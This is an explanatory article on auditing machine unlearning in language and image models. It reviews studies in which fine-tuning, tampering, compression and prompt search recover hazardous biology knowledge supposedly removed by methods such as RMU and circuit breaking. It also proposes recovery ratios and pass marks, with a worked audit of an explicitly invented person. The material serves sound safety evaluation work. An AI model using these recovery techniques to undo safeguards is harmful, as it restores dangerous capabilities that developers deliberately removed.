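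An early version of RMU lowered one model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell by only 1.5 points. But the model also lost much of its introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, as expected if the dangerous and ordinary knowledge are connected. The researchers didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the damage.

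They also reported signs that the removal was robust. An automated search for a prompt that would bring the knowledge back failed after seven hours, although they tried it on only one question from each of two subjects. Later that year, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) raised an RMU model's biology score from 29.9% to about the 64.4% it scored before unlearning, which showed that RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge.

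### Tampering with the model to find its limits

No auditor can try every prompt, since there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead test a model by changing its weights or activations, which is more than most attackers could do to a closed service. They borrow the idea of a safety margin from structural engineering, where a building has to withstand several times the load it will ever carry.

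They used eight methods to remove the biology knowledge tested by WMDP from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model from each method. Adding one model that was already public brought the total to 65. They tried five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering on every model, and the table shows some of the results. RR, also called circuit breaking, makes the model's activations on hazardous text perpendicular to the original ones. ELM is another method that trains the weights, and TAR trains the model against simulated tampering.

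| Method | Biology score | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering | Conversation quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

An auditor who used only prompts would have passed RR, since 28% is close to guessing. Tampering brought most of the knowledge back, and the retraining attacks needed at most 16 training steps. TAR resisted the tampering, but the model it produced could barely hold a conversation.

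Che and colleagues rank the methods with a single score. They take the drop in the biology score, subtract the drop in general ability, and divide by the largest drop possible:

[(biology before − biology after) − (general before − general after)] / (biology before − guessing)

RR scores 0.96 and ELM scores 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The formula doesn't include recovery, so ELM ranks second even though tampering restored everything ELM had removed.

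Tampering also helps estimate how much prompts can recover. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two retraining attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own prompt attack, which most of the team had never seen, and retraining matched or beat it on 60 models. So if retraining brings back little, prompts probably will too, but this isn't guaranteed, because the institute's prompts did better on the other five. All 65 models also came from the same original, and many were successive versions from one training run, so they are far from 65 independent trials.

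Researchers were still finding the same weakness in 2026. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known unlearning methods tested prevented a model from relearning WMDP's biology once the attacker had tried enough learning rates. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing methods fail when someone compresses the model to 4 bits, although when Hu and colleagues tried this, private details mostly stayed hidden.

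Some newer methods do better against small attacks. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) tested NPO with and without an added defence. After retraining on 60 examples, the model scored 63% on biology with NPO alone and 36% with the defence. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* also reports that its own addition lowers scores after retraining. But these defences may offer limited protection, because someone who can collect 60 examples can probably collect 600.

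All this matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter their weights. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a standard set of tests for such models, covering tampering attacks, defences, and retraining for harmless purposes that accidentally undoes a safeguard. It notes that the best open models are only several months behind closed ones, and that leading developers of closed models have warned that their own models may be reaching dangerous levels of capability.

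### Keeping the knowledge out of training

A developer can avoid unlearning by removing dangerous text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A keyword search first passed every document with fewer than two suspicious terms, which was more than 90% of them. In one version, a small classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to discard. A stricter version discarded them all. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training and didn't measurably harm the models' other abilities.

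The researchers also found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model could score well above chance (25%) without knowing any biology. They therefore used 868 questions that three other models couldn't answer from the options alone. They also ran a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The 36% scores for TAR and for the defended NPO model are hard to interpret because either model might have kept some knowledge or might just have been guessing well from the options.

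O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on 305 million tokens of biology papers over about 10,000 steps, which took 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models still resisted this training far better than models protected by circuit breaking. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, but quickly undid circuit breaking.

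These filtered models are close to the negative control that Che and colleagues' experiment lacked. If 10,000 steps can't fully teach the subject to a model that was first trained without it, then a model that regains it in 16 steps must have kept it. The two studies used different models, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, much as a model that has forgotten a person can still use a face supplied in a photograph. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that if someone can find the information with a search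 tool, the model adds little. That is reassuring when the information is a single fact, but less so when the model can read a hundred papers and explain how they fit together.

They also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping the model would learn the wrong facts. It didn't help, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the documents gave the models practice with biology questions, which made guessing easier.

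Developers have to filter data before they train a model, and a strict filter also removes a lot of harmless text. The strict filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested in 2025 removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. They noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. An auditor would need those details to tell a good filter from a useless one.

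### Putting the knowledge where it can be deleted

Any filter misses some documents, and the model learns from those. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way round this, in which training directs what the model learns about a chosen subject into one part of the network, and the developer deletes that part afterwards. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed the idea further in work for Anthropic's fellows programme. They set aside a small part of every layer and treated three kinds of text differently:

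- Text labelled as dangerous changes only the part set aside.
- Text labelled as safe trains the rest of the network with that part switched off.
- Unlabelled text trains everything in the normal way.

When training ends, the developer sets the weights in the reserved part to zero.

The method works even when many labels are missing. Once the reserved part has started to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. The researchers tested this by training a small model on stories in English and Spanish and then removing its Spanish. In one run, the training data included 144 million unlabelled tokens of Spanish. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on about one million tokens of it.

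They also removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, then retrained it until it predicted biology articles as well as a model that had not had biology removed. The table shows how much biology text the retraining took for each removal method. The strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

| How the biology was removed | Biology text needed to recover it |
|---|---|
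| RMU, after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filter, biology articles only | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| Reserved part, deleted | 92 million tokens |

Some of the last method's resistance to retraining came from its model being slightly worse at everything else. When the researchers compared it with filtered models that were equally weak overall, its advantage faded as retraining went on. The method also used about 6% more computing. The models were tiny, with at most 254 million weights, and the subject removed was ordinary biology. Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like filtering, to be weak when a prompt supplies the removed information.

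In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues from AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere reported a larger test in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained models with up to 5 billion weights, giving each model a separate removable module for each of several subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. Removing a module had almost the same effect as filtering that subject out of the training data, and the method needed one training run instead of five.

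They measure what remains as the share of normal training that a standard model would need to do equally well on the subject. When half the training text had no labels, the figure was 0.85 for filtering and 0.60 for removable modules. Both figures are high partly because predicting a virology paper takes a good deal of ordinary English, which no one wants to remove. The recovery test was small, using about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of O'Brien and colleagues' budget. Roland and colleagues say a larger attack should partly succeed even against filtered models.

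A provider could give approved virologists the full model and everyone else a version without the virology module. Roland and colleagues also suggest deleting such modules before releasing a model's weights to the public. An auditor should check that the provider deletes them rather than just switching them off.

None of this helps someone who wants her own data removed very much, because the developer has to choose the subjects before training begins and her request comes later.

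### Copying the model into a fresh one

Lee and colleagues looked for a way to get similar protection after training. Their first experiment casts doubt on judging unlearning by a model's answers. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. To remove the Korean, they then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically.

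When both models were retrained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. Its weights still held the language, although its outputs had not shown it. The same happened with models trained to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. So a model can match the retrained reference in all its outputs and still fail the recovery claim.

The researchers also trained a model from random weights to copy the same English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. Copying one model's outputs into another is called distillation, and it transfers only what shows in the outputs. This suggests a simple procedure of unlearning the capability in the usual way and then distilling the result into a fresh model. In most of their tests, this made the knowledge much harder to recover than unlearning alone did.

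Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α)·w + α·β·N

where w stands for the unlearned model's weights, N for random numbers, α for the amount of damage, and β for the strength of the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the model starts from scratch. More damage made the knowledge harder to recover but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the result was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computing. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

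The evidence is weaker for dangerous knowledge. On WMDP, the method made a 2-billion-weight model more resistant to retraining, but the model's general knowledge score fell by almost 5%, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. They may be right, but confirming it will take a bigger budget.

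A provider could also use distillation when removing people's data, and many already distil their models to make them cheaper to run. But a new model trained to copy all the old model's probabilities could also copy the very low ones that gradient ascent gives to true answers, so the auditor should check the distilled model's least likely answers too.

### What recovery should cost

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) said that unlearning should ideally survive attempts at extraction, unfamiliar situations such as foreign languages, and small amounts of fine-tuning. It didn't say how small. The later experiments suggest an answer, which is to compare the altered model with one that never had the knowledge:

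recovery ratio = cost of recovering the knowledge / cost of teaching it to a model that never knew it

For both models, the attacker's effort should be measured using the least demanding attack that reaches the same target score. A ratio near 1 means that the attacker gains almost nothing from the model's earlier training. If the strictly filtered model stands in for the model that never knew, Shilov and colleagues' figures give a ratio of about 0.14 for RMU and 1 for deleting part of the model. These ratios are approximate because both filtered models knew some biology.

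If a dangerous capability substantially returns after training on unrelated text, the unlearning has failed, just as it failed when training on other people's faces brought back Jennifer Aniston's. Łucki and colleagues similarly count unlearning as unsuccessful if someone can recover much of the knowledge without changing the weights, or by training on text almost unrelated to it.

Estimates of the effort an attacker needs should include collecting training text as well as computing. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run 100 training steps can easily run thousands more, but that good training text on a dangerous subject may take experts and a lot of money to collect. A defence that only multiplies the number of steps by ten may delay the attacker by one night, while one that forces them to find new expert material could stop them altogether.

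For a person, a ratio of 1 is about as much as anyone can ask, because whoever teaches a model her postcode must already have it and so learns nothing from the result. With a dangerous capability, an attacker may be able to train the model on papers they don't understand and get back a competent assistant. Even a ratio of 1 is then little reassurance if teaching the subject from scratch takes little effort. An audit of a dangerous capability therefore has to report that effort as well as the ratio, particularly for open weights, which nobody can take back if the effort required later falls.

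### Whether testing can ever be enough

No finite number of tests can prove that a model meets this standard. The ratio depends on the attack that needs the fewest resources, and an auditor knows only the best attack found so far. Someone may later find a better one, as happened with RMU. Xu and colleagues similarly argue in their survey of unlearning that a pass covers only the conditions tested and that a missing test leaves the claim unsupported. O'Brien and colleagues say their own attacks show only the minimum an attacker could achieve.

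The objection is correct, but some passes are still stronger evidence than others. A pass means more if the auditor tests harder than the expected attacker would, as Che and colleagues do. It also deserves more trust if the model was trained on filtered data than if it was edited with RMU. The edited model once had the knowledge, and RMU doesn't guarantee its removal, so the only evidence that it is gone is that attacks failed to recover it. The filtered model could have learned it only from documents that the filter missed. An auditor can sample the data to estimate how many there were, then use retraining to check that the model behaves as that estimate predicts.

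Neither argument covers a model that can derive the dangerous knowledge from ordinary science. Such a model could have a recovery ratio of exactly 1 and still be dangerous, because a model never trained on that knowledge would be dangerous too. To detect this danger, the developer has to test what the model can do, whatever was in its training data.

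## Setting the pass mark and wording the finding

There is no agreed standard for how much evidence of removal is enough. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) calls shared criteria an open problem for researchers and regulators, and notes that even full retraining does not prove unlearning to an outside observer. An auditor therefore has to set a pass mark for each claim, and should do so before seeing any results.

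### What the auditor may write

| Claim | Access needed | What must pass | Strongest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The live product, through anonymous accounts | Names, nicknames, descriptions and other languages, with an unblocked person as the positive control | "On this date, the product showed her in fewer than x% of answers to these prompts." |
| Influence | Training records and the weights | A full list of her records, a replay or proof of the retraining, and record-by-record membership tests | "We found no influence of the listed records on version 3." |
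| Recovery | The weights, and a model that never knew her | Input probes, relearning and compression, each with its controls | "With this much effort, we could not recover her more easily than from a model that never knew her." |
| Incapacity | The live product, including uploads | Photographs and text about her that the provider has never seen | "The product refused x% of our attempts to depict her from photographs." |

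The sentence in the last row is much weaker than the incapacity claim. No test can fully support that claim, because users could supply an unlimited number of different photographs and descriptions.

Finding no difference is also not enough for a pass, because a small test rarely detects one. The auditor should choose a margin, the largest acceptable excess over the control model's match rate, and pass the model only if the upper confidence limit on the excess is below that margin, so that a provider gains nothing by running a small test. Suppose the margin is half a percentage point and the control never produces her. Fifty portraits without a match are still consistent with a rate of about 7%, so the model fails. It needs at least 736 portraits without a match to pass.

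For the influence claim, the pass mark can be ε, the limit on how far an unlearned model may differ from a retrained one. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test ε by training a model on a random half of some candidate batches of data, unlearning that half, and guessing from the result which batches the model had trained on. The more often they guess right over many repetitions, the larger ε must be.

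Methods with mathematical guarantees had very small lower limits on ε, so the test did not contradict their guarantees. For gradient ascent and other methods without guarantees, the lower limit often exceeded 50. A guarantee with ε that high would be worthless, because some outcome could be e⁵⁰ times more likely after unlearning than after retraining. The experiments used small images and Shakespeare's text. Few providers could afford to train a large model repeatedly.

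### Robust unlearning

*RUB* (Xuan and Li, 2025) proposes a stricter standard called robust unlearning. The changed model must behave like a retrained reference model and must not produce the removed content for any input.

Image classifiers can meet this standard. Xuan and Li altered each forgotten picture very slightly, searching for a change that would make the model recognise it again. On one collection, a model unlearned with SalUn recognised 6% of the forgotten pictures before this search and almost all after it. A retrained model recognised none before or after the search.

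The evidence on generative models is harder to interpret. Averaged over nudity and four kinds of object, a prompt search raised the recovery rate from 9% to 67% for ESD, from 4% to 51% for SalUn and from 2% to 14% for AdvUnlearn. None of the targets was a person, and there was no retrained image generator to compare with.

Xuan and Li also tested models that fill in masked pictures. After unlearning with SalUn, the reconstructions of forgotten pictures were very poor, with an FID of 331 (lower is better). Small calculated changes to the input brought this down to 134, not far from the 103 before unlearning. But the search for those changes used the original model's output as its target, so the changes themselves may have supplied some of the missing picture.

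The two halves of the standard also conflict, because the retrained reference model would fail the second half if it could draw a woman from an uploaded photograph. The conflict disappears if the second half requires only that recovery be no easier than from the reference model. An auditor should use this version, which is the recovery claim.

### Why a good benchmark score is not a pass

*LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 papers on unlearning in language models. In 82% of them, researchers judged success with separate sets of questions about what the model should forget and what it should keep.

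That separation makes the test easy to beat. Thaker and colleagues left a model unchanged and added a filter that refused whenever a forgotten author's full name appeared. On TOFU, the filter caught at least 99.7% of the questions about forgotten authors and blocked none of the others. Another method, ECO, used a classifier to spot the hazardous questions in WMDP. The classifier relied on the word "college", which appeared in the introductions to many harmless questions. Without the introductions, it was right only 37% of the time.

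Mixed questions reveal such shortcuts. Thaker and colleagues asked about a forgotten author, Nikolai Abilov, and a retained one, Adwoa Ampomah, in the same prompt. A retrained model invented an answer about Abilov and answered correctly about Ampomah. A model trained to refuse refused both questions, while a model using ECO answered both. In another test, they replaced one wrong option in ordinary multiple-choice questions with "SARS-CoV-2". The right answer was still among the options, but a model treated with RMU did little better than guessing.

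An auditor can add mixed questions with almost no extra work. Thaker and colleagues also recommend keeping some questions back and stating whether the attacker can see the weights or only the answers, whether they can ask a few questions or any number, and whether they can use an older version of the model. They prefer methods with proofs to any amount of testing, but those methods are still largely impractical for large language models, so for now most claims will depend on tests.

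### When a weaker claim is enough

Bogen and colleagues argue that removing data and controlling outputs are different goals, and that neither guarantees the other. A model retrained without a woman's phone number might still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like from other people's numbers. Someone told that the number has been "removed" will probably expect it to be gone from both the model's weights and its outputs.

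They doubt that unlearning will ever bring full legal compliance, but they don't dismiss partial measures. They want regulators to decide what counts as reasonable best efforts in each setting, then ask whether a developer made those efforts instead of demanding perfect results. A 2019 ruling by the European Court of Justice provides a precedent. It let Google keep links visible outside the EU, provided that Google prevented or, "at the very least, seriously discourage[d]" searchers inside the EU from reaching them.

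A weaker claim can therefore be useful if it is worded honestly. For Arve Hjalmar Holmen, for example, a tested block on the murder story would be a real remedy, but it would be misleading for the provider to describe that block as removal. An auditor who has tested only outputs shouldn't sign any sentence that contains "forgotten", "deleted" or "removed".

### A complete file for one person

Nadia Ferrow and all the figures in this example are invented. She is a physiotherapist who pulled a swimmer from a river in 2023, after which several hundred news sites reprinted the same photographs and interview. A provider makes the recovery claim about her for version 3 of its image and language models. The auditor has the weights for three versions of each model: version 3, the version from just before the removal, and version 1, whose training data ended in 2022.

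Ferrow gives the auditor 60 photographs that the provider has never seen. The auditor uses 15 to set up the identity detector, 25 to learn a substitute word and 20 for the relearning test, so the detector never compares a portrait with a picture that helped to produce it. The chosen similarity threshold accepts 92% of her other photographs and one in 4,000 photographs of women of similar age and colouring.

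Before the removal, the image model drew Ferrow in 22% of portraits prompted with her name, and the language model gave her old address in 31% of replies, so there was something to remove. Version 3 of the image model still draws a clear face in 98% of portraits, and both models retain what they learned about the people they were meant to keep.

The auditor sends the ordinary prompts through the public service from anonymous accounts and runs the other probes on the weights.

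| Test | Attempts on each model | Hits, version 3 | Hits, version 1 (never knew her) | Excess could be as high as | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her name in ordinary image prompts | 3,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.24 points | 0.5 points |
| Optimised image prompts | 500 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 points | 2 points |
| Learned word in image prompts | 1,000 | 312 | 297 | 7.3 points | 10 points |
| Her old address | 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 points | 0.5 points |
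| 13 other facts, reworded questions | 2,600 | 221 | 208 | 2.7 points | 5 points |

The fifth column is U − L. U is the highest rate for version 3 that would still give so few hits 2.5% of the time, which makes it the solution of

Σ C(n, k)·Uᵏ(1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed over k from 0 to the number of hits

L is the lowest rate for version 1 that would give, 2.5% of the time, at least as many hits as were observed. L and the other limit together bound the excess with at least 95% confidence.

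Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, applied the same kind of upper limit, the Clopper–Pearson bound, to a model that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter. The model appeared to have done so when it always chose the likeliest token, but with random sampling the limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

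The learned word produced Ferrow's face in almost a third of attempts, but it did so nearly as often on a model that had never seen her, so most of the likeness came from the 25 photographs. Without that comparison, the result would look like a failure. The pass mark for this test is loose because anyone who can run it already has photographs of her. The address has its own row because an average over 14 facts could hide a failure on it.

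The auditor also tries to spell out her old postcode, first with the most likely characters and then with the least likely. The first attempt matches one of the six characters and the second matches none, which is no better than guessing might do. Further training on half of her facts recovers no more from the language model than from version 1, and neither does compression to 4 bits. Compression doesn't bring her face back either.

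Before running the relearning test on the image model, the auditor decides to fail version 3 if it relearns Ferrow's face in fewer steps than it needs for any of 19 women who were not in its training data. The auditor then trains version 3 separately on Ferrow and on each of the 19. Ferrow's face returns after 185 steps. The other women take between 140 and 260 steps, with a median of 190, and version 1 learns them at about the same speed.

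Because the model must pass every test, the auditor doesn't need to correct for running several. A model that truly exceeds any mark in the table has at most a 5% chance of passing. But each test is another chance for an honest provider to fail through bad luck, so the rules should specify in advance when it may ask for a larger sample.

The auditor can then write:

> We tested version 3 of both models between 2 and 20 November 2026, with access to the weights. We could not recover Nadia Ferrow more easily, within the stated margins and with the effort listed, than from versions that never trained on her. Portraits prompted with her name showed her at most 0.3 percentage points more often than portraits from those versions (95% confidence). This finding does not cover photographs or text that a user supplies, and it lapses when either model changes.

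The 0.3 allows for the 8% of likenesses that the detector misses. Any public version should leave out her name.

### The same file with one failure

Suppose Ferrow's face had returned after 60 steps instead of 185, sooner than any of the other 19. That would happen by chance only one time in 20. The gap would also be very wide. The recovery ratio, estimated here as her steps divided by the median for the new faces, would drop from 0.97 to 0.32.

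Good results elsewhere can't make up for this one. Xu and colleagues recommend recording each kind of evidence separately and not combining it into a single score, and this file shows why. "Passed all but one test" would be true, but it would hide the result that matters most to anyone who can get hold of the weights. The finding for the image model becomes:

> Version 3 of the image model still holds information about Nadia Ferrow's face. With further training, it relearned her face in about a third of the steps it needed to learn a new one. People who typed her name into the public service saw her in 2 of 3,000 portraits. These results support a claim that the service blocks her, but not that the model has forgotten her.

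The finding for the language model doesn't change, because that is a separate model with its own tests. If the provider had already published the image model's weights, the sentence about the public service would do little to reassure her.

### Who chooses the probes

A provider that chooses its own tests can usually find some that its model passes. Xue and colleagues warn that providers may report only favourable results, and they cite work in which the same model passed one verification test and failed another.

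A standard list of probes would only partly help. Gupta and colleagues compared which questions caused leaks in four unlearned models, and found pairwise correlations between −0.02 and 0.29. A list that finds leaks in one model may therefore miss them in another. The auditor should choose the probes, record them before testing, and adapt some of them to the model under test.

The provider should also disclose any probes it trained the model to resist, because passing those is weak evidence that the model would pass others. In Ferrow's file, if the provider had trained the image model against optimised prompts, the auditor should report the row for those prompts but not count it towards a pass. If the provider won't say what it trained against, the auditor should assume it trained against every published probe.

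### How long a finding lasts

A finding applies to one set of weights, so the report should identify them by a digital fingerprint as well as a version number. Even a small update can undo a removal, as it did for some of the celebrities erased with MACE. Xu and colleagues want auditors to test again after updates and further use.

Rerunning the whole file for every update would be expensive. A reasonable minimum is to repeat the ordinary prompts, the best probe from the previous audit and the relearning test whenever the weights change. If the provider changes only the filters, sampling settings or search tools, the auditor needs to repeat only the tests on the live product.

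A finding can also become outdated without any change to the model if someone publishes a better probe, as happened with RMU. An auditor might therefore have a finding about a hosted model expire after a year. An expiry date doesn't protect anyone if the weights are published, because people will keep their copies after it passes, so the auditor should demand wider safety margins before the release.

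### When to block or withdraw the model instead

Blocking is the better remedy when the harm comes from what people see, as with a false accusation, and when users can supply the person's face themselves. It is also quick, so a provider can block first and work on removal afterwards. It does nothing for someone who objects that the provider trained on her data without consent. As Bogen and colleagues point out, that person needs her data removed from the training set, and may have no objection to what the model produces.

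Regulators sometimes order a company to delete a whole model. Bogen and colleagues consider this extreme as a response to one person's request, because the model also contains what it learned from everyone else. They suggest that providers could collect requests and handle many of them in one retraining. Withdrawing a model is easier to justify when removal has failed, the potential harm is serious and the weights are about to become public, because the provider can't prevent copies after that.

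If Ferrow's image model had failed, the provider could keep blocking her name, check uploads against her face if she agreed to let it store the necessary record, and leave her photographs out of the next full training run. It should not release version 3's weights in the meantime.
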